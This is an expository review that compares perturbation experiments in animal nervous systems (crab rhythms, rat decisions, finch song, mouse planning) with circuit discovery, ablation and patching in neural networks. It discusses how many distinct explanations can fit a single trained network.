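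If many circuits produce the normal rhythm, recording more of it won't distinguish them, but changing the temperature might. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) reasoned in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* that because heat affects every process in the nervous system, but to different degrees, animals with different circuits might respond to it differently.

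*In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* describes an experiment of this kind on live crabs. The researchers warmed the animals from 11°C to 28°C while recording the heart in twelve of them and the pyloric muscles in nine. Both rhythms sped up and then became irregular, or "crashed". The heart began to fail at different temperatures in different crabs, and recovered on cooling. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) cites several studies in which extreme temperatures made the pyloric circuits of different animals crash in different ways. Such temperatures are a good example of Craver's non-standard conditions.

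Circuit activity is more varied when the rhythm fails than when it is normal. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022), Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues collected recordings from 426 crabs under normal and disturbed conditions and cut them into 94,844 stretches of 20 seconds. In 57% of these, the PD and LP neurons burst regularly in alternation. The rest showed several kinds of failure, such as a silent LP neuron or a PD neuron that kept bursting while LP skipped beats. Rival explanations that all predict a regular rhythm may well predict different failures. Even under normal conditions, every measure of the rhythm varied more between the 346 crabs recorded than within a single crab.

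Crabs also differ in age, health and much else, so a difference in how their rhythms crash doesn't prove a difference in their circuits. Simulations avoid this problem. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses an updated version of the 2004 model to simulate 100 circuits with different conductances and similar rhythms. It changes each circuit's conductances at random, by up to 100%, and counts how often the rhythm survives. The circuits differed in how much change they could tolerate, but in every one, changes to the cells' own ion channels did more damage than changes to the synapses.

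Onasch and Gjorgjieva tried to infer a circuit's properties from how it responds to disturbance. They paired 750 model neurons in all 281,625 possible ways, with each neuron inhibiting the other, and found that 137,028 pairs could fire in steady alternation. They then weakened or strengthened one type of ion channel at a time in 7,690 of the working circuits. Certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond, even when the other conductances were unknown. The response to a disturbance therefore provides information about those combinations that is missing from the normal rhythm.

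This also means that blocking one part can't reveal its role in every circuit and condition. Bernard points out that a drug that blocks a particular potassium channel might weaken the rhythm in one circuit and do nothing in another. Averaging over animals would then give a moderate effect that neither circuit shows. According to *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, one current can take over another's contribution as the temperature changes, so even in a single circuit, blocking a current may have quite different effects in the cold and in the heat.

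### Rats that do one task in different ways

Researchers studying the stomach circuit had to find out by trial which disturbances would separate the candidates. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, derived their candidates mathematically and used the derivation to choose what to measure. They trained rats to respond to 1.3-second sequences of sound pulses, each coming from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. A cue indicated whether to respond to location, by turning towards the side with more pulses, or to pitch, by turning right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. The same sounds could therefore require opposite turns, depending on the cue.

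A rat has to keep a running tally of the relevant pulses and ignore the rest. Suppose that this tally is a position along a line in the space of neural activity, where each neuron's firing rate is one dimension. Between pulses the position stays put. A pulse can push the activity along the line, in which case the movement lasts. It can also push the activity off to the side, in which case the activity drifts back to the line but may land further along it. With only one sideways direction, the final movement is

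x + k·y,

where x is the push along the line, y is the push to the side, and k is how far the activity ends up moving along the line for each unit of sideways push. The value of k depends on the connections among the neurons that keep the tally. For a pulse to count more when it is relevant, at least one of x, y and k must differ between the two contexts. The difference in final movement is

Δ(x + k·y) = Δx + k̄·Δy + ȳ·Δk,

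where Δ means the relevant value minus the irrelevant one and a bar means the average of the two. Pagan and colleagues call the three terms direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation. On their assumptions, every network that does the task uses one of these or a mixture. The table gives a simple example of each.

| Solution | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse | Movement at once (relevant, irrelevant) | Final movement (relevant, irrelevant) |
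|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | x = 1, y = 0, k = 1 | x = 0, y = 0, k = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Indirect input modulation | x = 0, y = 1, k = 1 | x = 0, y = 0, k = 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Selection vector modulation | x = 0, y = 1, k = 1 | x = 0, y = 1, k = 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

An influential earlier study of monkeys favoured selection vector modulation because artificial recurrent networks trained on a similar task used it and their activity resembled the monkeys'. Pagan and colleagues found that the study's analysis could not have detected a change in the inputs, so it was almost bound to favour selection vector modulation. When they used an analysis that could detect such a change, 1,000 newly trained networks still clustered near selection vector modulation. However, they also engineered networks for every mixture of the three solutions, and the averaged activity of all of these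 resembled the animals' too. The trained networks therefore provided a how-possibly explanation, and the resemblance was no reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

The response to single pulses better distinguishes the three solutions. Under direct input modulation, a relevant pulse immediately moves the tally further than an irrelevant one, while under the other two solutions this difference develops gradually. In the seven rats with neural recordings, how quickly the difference developed varied widely between animals, and even between location and pitch in the same animal.

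The theory also makes predictions about behaviour. If the gap opens slowly, a pulse just before the decision has no time to be sorted into relevant or irrelevant, so the cue should affect early pulses more than late ones. If the gap opens at once, the cue should affect all pulses equally. The researchers estimated the neural speed from pulses in the first half of each trial and the behavioural effect from pulses in the second half, so that shared data could not explain a correlation between them. Across the seven rats and two properties, the correlation was −0.73. The theory predicts a negative correlation because a neural gap that grows after each pulse implies a behavioural effect that shrinks as the decision approaches.

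This is good evidence that the rats differed in mechanism, since noise in the recordings would not predict an animal's choices. However, it comes from only 14 pairs of measurements, and the correlation was statistically weaker for either property alone. The test also can't distinguish indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, because both are slow. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) studied this ambiguity using simpler artificial networks. They confirmed that selection vector modulation is impossible if a network's table of connection strengths is the product of two lists of numbers. From networks with richer connections, they derived patterns in single neurons and in whole populations that should reveal it.

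### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

Many experiments on brains silence an area and observe the effect on behaviour, much as an interpretability researcher ablates a component. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that the result can depend on how long the area has been silent. They studied zebra finches, whose adult males sing a stable, learned courtship song. In these birds, an area called Nif excites another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the song's timing.

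The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, which began singing again two days later with much the same songs as before. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with an injected drug. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of a young finch, or of an adult without HVC. The drug leaking into HVC did not cause this change, because the same dose injected nearer to HVC, but outside Nif, had no effect.

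The silencing results suggest that the song depends on Nif, but the lesion results suggest otherwise. To find out why they differ, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the lesion was nearly complete, HVC's activity dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's background activity then recovered over several hours, the song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song had returned by the third. Simulated HVC neurons recovered in a similar way if they adjusted their own firing thresholds to make up for the lost input.

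Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif's role in adult song is permissive, meaning that HVC needs Nif's input to keep working normally, but that input supplies none of the information that makes up the song. An instructive area would supply such information. They found the same conflict in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats with permanent damage there could still perform it when tested days later. One rat went through both procedures. None of the rats had practised between the damage and the test, so they had not relearned the skill.

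A lesion can also make an area look less important than it is. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanently destroying either one causes only a passing deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. So recovery from a lesion may mean either that the area contributed nothing essential or that another area can do the same job. Otchy and colleagues had more reason to choose the first explanation because they had seen HVC's original activity return. However, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that finches whose inhibitory HVC neurons had been permanently muted lost their song within ten days and later regained it, even though their brain activity had only partly returned to its earlier form.

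### Silencing one side or both

Combining interventions can reveal more than any one of them alone, as a 2016 experiment on mice showed. The mice received an instruction, waited, and then made the movement it called for. During the wait, the activity of neurons in a planning area at the front of both hemispheres predicted the movement. Hu and colleagues set out three ways the brain might maintain this activity. Each hemisphere might maintain it alone, the two might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other.

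The researchers briefly switched off one side with a laser. The silenced side should have lost the plan for good if each side worked alone, and both sides should have lost it if they depended on each other. Instead, the silenced side quickly recovered the right activity once the laser was off, and Janelia's *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* reports that the mice carried on as if nothing had happened.

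The plan could have come back from the other hemisphere or from a store elsewhere in the brain, so the researchers silenced both sides. This time the activity did not recover before the wait ended, which suggests that the other hemisphere had restored the plan. Hu and colleagues describe the two sides as partly redundant modules, each able to keep the plan and restore it in the other.

Even this answer did not hold for every mouse. Researchers later recorded from both hemispheres at once and found that in some mice a disturbance on one side did not spread, and the other side kept the plan. In mice without this separation, the plan did not survive silencing of one side.

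### What carries over to artificial networks

Interpretability researchers can read every weight, record every activation and run the same input with and without an intervention. Any change in the output is then due to the intervention, and the researchers can restore the network exactly afterwards. An ablated network's weights are fixed, so it doesn't retune itself over hours as HVC did. But later components sometimes make up for a missing one within the same run, an effect called self-repair.

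Knowing every parameter of a circuit or network does not make its mechanism obvious. Prinz, Bucher and Marder set every conductance in their simulated circuits, yet for many of the circuits they could see no immediate reason for the behaviour. The researchers who first analysed the recurrent networks trained on the monkey task also had all the weights, but their method could not detect two of the three solutions.

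Training may produce less variety than evolution and experience do. Pagan and colleagues' trained networks clustered in one part of the range of possible solutions, while the rats were more spread out. This gives neuroscientists a reason to be cautious about using trained networks as models of the brain. It slightly helps researchers who study the networks themselves, because knowing which solutions training favours gives them a reason to consider some candidates more likely before testing any. But Pagan and colleagues found this clustering with one task and one training method, and He and colleagues' parity networks did differ from one another.

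Variation between individuals is also less of a problem when the question is about only one of them. A biologist usually wants to know how lobsters in general produce the rhythm, and she can't do every experiment on the same lobster. Someone deciding whether to release a particular language model can do all her experiments on that model, though she has to repeat the important ones after retraining it, because the new version may produce the same behaviour in a different way.

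The many-to-one problem takes a different form in artificial networks. In a lobster, researchers know the rhythm but not most of the conductances, so they are uncertain which of many physical circuits the animal has. An artificial network's weights specify its physical circuit completely, and the uncertainty is about which simpler description of those weights is correct, as with Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

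## How many explanations fit one trained network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, given the model's assumptions, allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations of networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same stated criteria. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the criteria as well as the network, since thousands of explanations may meet loose criteria when only one meets stricter ones.

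They divide the field's methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what each part computes. In "what-then-where", they choose an algorithm that could do the task, then search the network for activations that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would.

### Every explanation of a small XOR network

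Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. For each circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and ran what remained. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A gate outputs 0 or 1, but a neuron's activation can be any number, so they had to choose a cut-off for each neuron and count activations above it as 1. They worked forward from the inputs and kept every set of cut-offs that made each neuron a gate consistent with the gates before it. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

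Another network of the same size shows why there are so many interpretations. One of its neurons has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when a single input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. If the cut-off is set so that only the high activation counts as 1, the neuron is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. If the middling activation also counts as 1, the neuron is a NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. A neighbouring neuron has the same three levels, so a researcher can call either one NAND and the other NOR. There are further choices for later neurons, which bring the total for this one circuit to 24 interpretations.

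The gates are several descriptions of one computation. The neuron has three activation levels, and each gate ignores the difference between two of them. Intervening on the neuron can show which differences the rest of the network uses. If the rest of the network uses only the NAND distinction, replacing the high activation with the middle one should leave the output unchanged.

The what-then-where search used interventions of this kind to test two hand-picked algorithms. It matched each algorithm's intermediate values to groups of neurons, swapped activations between runs and checked whether the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect mappings, not counting those that a broader mapping already covered. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so a perfect score did not identify the network's algorithm.

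The test did better on the network with the NAND and NOR neurons. The researchers tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a fixed depth on this network, and only four passed. All four compute a OR b and a AND b, or the negations of these, and combine them as algorithm A does. Two add a step that makes no difference. In effect, the test identified one algorithm but not which of two neurons carries a OR b. The two possibilities are still incompatible explanations by Méloux and colleagues' definition, but someone who only wants to know the algorithm could ignore the difference.

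### Larger networks, more tasks and simpler explanations

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The true number of circuit interpretations is higher, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

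Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations. The number fell as the tasks increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. This may be because a network with spare neurons allows more alternative explanations than one that needs all its neurons. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which should reduce the number of explanations, but they also have far more parts, which should increase it. The toy experiments can't show which effect is larger.

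Simplicity isn't enough to pick out one explanation. Algorithms A and B use three gates each, so they tie on gate count. Even when one circuit has fewer neurons, Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra neuron is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation.

Extra criteria can narrow the choice further. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, describes a toy network in which several circuits got perfect scores when the tests covered only the circuit itself. Two further tests checked whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour on its own and whether disturbing it destroyed the behaviour. One set of neurons did best on both. But several circuits used those same neurons with different connections, and nothing distinguished these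 circuits.

### How an automated search picks a circuit

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use programs that return a single circuit. A widely used program, ACDC, treats the model as a graph in which an edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output. It starts with all the edges and works back from the end of the model. At each edge, it replaces the current value with the value from a corrupted input, on which the behaviour can't occur. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold, it deletes the edge permanently.

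The order of testing can decide the result. Suppose either of two routes is enough to carry the answer. The program deletes whichever it tests first, then keeps the other because it is now essential. Reversing the order would leave the other route instead, and neither circuit would show that there was an alternative.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2 small. The circuits it found had 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so this variation is noise in the method, even if it partly reflects real alternatives inside the model.

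In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), three of the researchers behind the XOR study argue that every discovered circuit is a statistical estimate:

circuit = selection rule(estimated importance of each component, settings).

The circuit that researchers find depends on the model, on the inputs they sample to estimate each component's importance, and on the thresholds they set for selecting components. They seldom report how much the circuit would change with a different sample, which would be the equivalent of a pollster's margin of error.

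### Testing whether different circuits do different work

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find their 75 circuits for copying rare and common tokens. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target, ten more tokens and then the first five again, and the model should then produce the target. In the corrupted prompts, other tokens replaced the repeated five. In the largest of the five Pythia models, the circuits from three searches on the same kind of token shared only 21–27% of their edges.

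Circuits for different kinds of token overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same kind. To find out whether this reflected different work, the researchers took the edges found with only one kind of token, added them to the edges found in all conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on other kinds of token / gain on the same kind.

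Edges specialised for rare tokens should help mainly with rare tokens, giving a value well below 1. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In the largest model, the edges added 76 percentage points on their own kind of token and 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points. The researchers also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common tokens. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts used the same kind of token.

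The shared core's performance also depends on how the core is defined. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance, but in the largest model, edges found in all five recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The stricter definition excludes any step that a few of the searches routed through different edges.

For comparison, the researchers calculated transfer efficiency in the small transformers they had trained to follow either of two rules. Copying from the prompt relied on attention heads, while using a memorised table relied on MLP blocks. Transfer efficiency between the two was about −0.06, so the measure does fall when the mechanisms use different components.

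For the copying task, then, most of the variety among the circuits comes from noise in the method, and the circuits are several descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the models also contain independent pathways that can replace one another. They say that showing such pathways exist would require ablating several of the circuits.

They also found that source-level scoring, the usual way of scoring circuits, can hide how incomplete they are. Suppose an attention head sends its output to twenty later components and the search keeps only one of those connections. Edge-level scoring leaves that connection intact and corrupts the other nineteen, while source-level scoring leaves all twenty intact because the head belongs to the circuit. In the largest model, switching from edge-level to source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the edges that the search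 found in every condition from about 12% to about 97%, so most of the apparent success came from connections outside the proposed circuit.

The level of description also affects whether circuits look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared versions of a model trained to predict steps in formal proofs. The circuits shared many attention heads but few connections, and the overlap in heads fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The high overlap in heads and low overlap in connections describe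 the same circuits at different levels, while the effect of tie-breaking is noise.

### A study that found circuits were not interchangeable

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion using indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, varying the edge-scoring method, the kind of ablation, the corrupted inputs, the success metric, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Just under half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit.

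A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about where the model does the work. About 48% of the circuits pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones. Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but circuits can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

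The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Here it was 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits could not be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a token | Choosing between two names |
| What varied | The tokens, with the search method fixed | The search method and the prompts |
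| Edges in common | 37–80% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% on average in the four larger models | 51% for the smallest circuits, 95% for the largest |
| Examples on which two circuits agreed | 78–93% in the four larger models | 52% for the smallest circuits, 92% for the largest |

The circuits' low accuracy explains much of the disagreement. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were about as accurate as guessing between the two names. If two circuits both fail at a task, comparing their answers can't show whether the model has one mechanism or several. A ten-edge circuit may also contain only part of a mechanism that spans the whole model, so one search can find an early part and another a late one.

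The largest circuits were accurate, but their kappa was close to zero. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, close to the 92% that Mahale observed. The low kappa therefore means only that the circuits made their few mistakes on different examples.

The same calculation for Bayat Makou and colleagues' four larger models gives an expected agreement of 79% to 92%, almost exactly what they found. Their circuits might well have had a kappa near zero too, even though the transfer tests and swapped activations suggest a single mechanism. Kappa may mostly reflect random damage from pruning. The high agreement between their circuits is also little evidence of a shared mechanism, so their case for one depends on the transfer and activation-swapping tests.

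Changing the method also changes the question being tested. Ablating to zero and patching from a corrupted sentence remove different information, just as patching from the Louvre sentence and from an Italian one would. Mahale's result therefore mainly reflects noise in the method, if noise includes the researcher's choices, and it doesn't show whether there are several mechanisms. The random seed made almost no difference. The circuits weren't arbitrary, though. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42% for random circuits.

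### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen and colleagues studied the same task and model but required every circuit to do the task well. They trained a set of on/off switches, one per edge, until the edges left on could choose the right name with all other edges set to zero. Then they repeated the training with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96 of them. Both scored 100%. After twenty searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

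They conclude that the model contains several mechanisms, all active in normal operation, but one of their own results counts against this. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though 1,193 edges of the other circuit were still in place. If that other circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working, unless the 96 edges the circuits share were crucial. A search over tens of thousands of switches can find a subnetwork that could do the task, but this doesn't show that the full model relies on it, so such a circuit is a how-possibly explanation.

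The circuits also have more in common than the small overlap suggests, because the 11 shared edges alone were enough to get over 90% of examples right. Three of those edges, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, were enough for 87%. Removing these three from the existing circuits cut average accuracy to 52%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. However, Chen and colleagues could still find good circuits without the three edges when they treated each order of the two names separately.

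A stricter criterion made the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues also used another search method, which normally requires the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Repeated searches with this criterion found 787 edges in total, of which 226 were common to all the searches. When the researchers required only that the circuit produce the right name, the searches found 644 edges, of which 35 were common to all.

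Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the edges' contributions to the answer approximately add up, a large network will contain many sets of edges with nearly the same total. The answer doesn't change as long as the correct name stays ahead, so small differences between the totals don't matter. This argument works even if the network has only one mechanism spread over many edges.

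### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, provides evidence for this reading at the level of neurons. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then asked three small models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify the main character, Simba.

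For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model's preference switched to the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Patching random neurons never did this. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer.

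Separate subsets were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer's lead over the intermediate answer (the difference between their scores) was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact difference needs to be checked on new questions.

Simple addition would produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons can switch the answer, so the group divides into four separate sets that each suffice. If the lead is 6.5, a set needs seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. In Yavuz's data, the rescaled sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. So the separate subsets are better understood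 as several descriptions of one distributed effect than as several mechanisms.

Yavuz's groups also transferred differently from Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits. The groups worked on rephrasings of the same question but had only weak effects on other two-step questions. The two results are compatible because copying a rare token and copying a common one require the same operation, whereas questions about Simba and about the Eiffel Tower need different facts. Transfer is evidence of a shared mechanism only for the step the inputs have in common.

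A separate experiment on capital cities shows that even a group of neurons with similar effects on new questions may reveal little. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, and the effect was similar on new questions. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations barely varied between questions. The model needed these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

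### Several mechanisms for one task

Some of the variation between circuits seems to come from the model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. When an attention head attended strongly to a token, they divided the head's input into the contributions of earlier components and removed the most influential contributions until the attention fell below a threshold. They called the removed contributions "signals" and repeated the procedure on the components that produced them.

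For indirect object identification, the circuits formed clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in a Pythia model they depended on smaller differences in wording. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which suggests that the model has several mechanisms for finding the right name. Comparing only the components would miss these differences. They may also explain why Chen and colleagues could do without their three-edge path once they treated the two name orders as separate tasks.

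Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which circuits found on one variant of a task often reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on other variants. The copying circuits, by contrast, worked on all kinds of token. Poor transfer between variants is better evidence for several mechanisms than a difference in edges would be. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model processes in similar ways, then searching for one circuit per group. A standard search over the mixed examples can merge the mechanisms into a single circuit that may not describe any of them, just as Bernard's average of the two square roots of 4 is neither root.

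## What ablation and patching can and cannot show

Circuit searches use ablation and patching to decide which components matter, so flaws in those interventions carry over into the circuits. Researchers still prefer intervening to merely reading information out of a network, because a network may hold information that it doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes this plain. It has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

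units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

An observer can read x perfectly from unit 1 or unit 3, but only unit 3 affects the output, because unit 1 has a weight of 0. Unit 2 is always 0, so an observer can learn nothing about x from it, but setting it to another value would change the output.

In larger networks, researchers look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Hu and colleagues point to language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on, and to evidence that a probe's accuracy doesn't track how much the behaviour depends on the information. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. A successful probe therefore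 identifies information that the network may use, and an intervention can then test whether it does.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the experimenter disables everything else. Necessity and sufficiency are usually matters of degree, so researchers calculate the share of the behaviour that is lost in the first case and the share that remains in the second.

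*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of language models that take audio, gives a common formula for sufficiency. The experimenter runs the model on a clean input, where the behaviour occurs, but replaces every activation outside the circuit with its value on a counterfactual input, which serves as a baseline. Then

share recovered = (circuit's score − counterfactual score) / (clean score − counterfactual score).

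Suppose the right answer leads by 3 on the clean input and trails by 1 on the counterfactual one, a difference of 4. If the answer still leads by 2 when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with counterfactual ones, the circuit recovers (2 + 1) / 4 = 75% of the behaviour. If replacing only the activations inside the circuit reduces the lead from 3 to 1, the model loses (3 − 1) / 4 = 50% of the behaviour. The circuit is enough for three quarters of the behaviour, but the model depends on it for only half, perhaps because other components can do some of the same work.

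Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean the share of the clean behaviour that a circuit recovers, although this measure compares only outputs. It can fall below 0% if a patch pushes the output the wrong way, or rise above 100% if the patch overshoots the clean behaviour, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known circuit in a language model, for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In the earlier example, where John gives a drink to Mary, "John" is the repeated name and "Mary" is the right answer. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

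The model has 144 attention heads. The researchers worked back from the output, looking first for heads that directly changed the scores of the names, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and records its position |
| Previous token | Writes information about the first "John" into the position after it |
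| Induction | Uses that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | Carries the result to the last word and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over when someone removes the name movers |

Several experiments tested what the heads do as well as whether they matter. To test whether name movers copy names, the researchers used the weights to calculate what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on which name is repeated or where it first occurred. Patching in activations from sentences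 with a different position reduced the lead almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Activations from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect, which suggests that the duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on the position.

The account also predicted that if the model finds the answer by rejecting repeated names, it should struggle when "Mary" is repeated too. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

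On its own, the circuit produced a lead of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's. Later tests have supported its outline but not its neat division of labour between heads. Makelov and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream that carries the order of the names at the point expected from the circuit. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and patching it made the model choose the wrong name 75% of the time. But Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched for the same information in each head of layer 8 (counting from 0) and found that no head could change the answer alone. Together, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer changed it less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. The named heads are the strongest contributors to a process spread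 over many heads. Franco and colleagues complicated this account further by finding that the heads receive different signals for different name orders.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but its lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads were now supplying the name. Before the removal, four of these had looked much like name movers, but others had behaved differently. Two, for example, had attended equally to both names and copied them. The researchers suspected that dropout was the cause, since this training technique randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness, but they didn't test this.

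Self-repair means that an ablation measures a difference:

observed drop = component's contribution − what later components make up.

A drop of 5% could mean a small contribution or a large one that the network almost entirely replaced. There is no fixed correction for this, because the amount of repair varies from input to input, as Hu and colleagues note. In the zebra finches, by contrast, suddenly silencing an area made it look more important to the song than it was.

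Path patching avoids much of this problem by replacing a head's output only along chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced its output only on the direct path to the final scores and kept all other heads at their normal values. The backup heads then couldn't react to the change, so the name movers' large contribution was visible.

Joint ablation also helps by removing possible replacements. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any one MLP block after the first, but failed when they removed all eleven. Someone who tested the blocks one at a time might have concluded that none mattered. However, removing eleven blocks at once may do damage that has little to do with the task.

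They used joint ablation to test whether the circuit was complete, by removing the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M. With F as the average lead of the right name,

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

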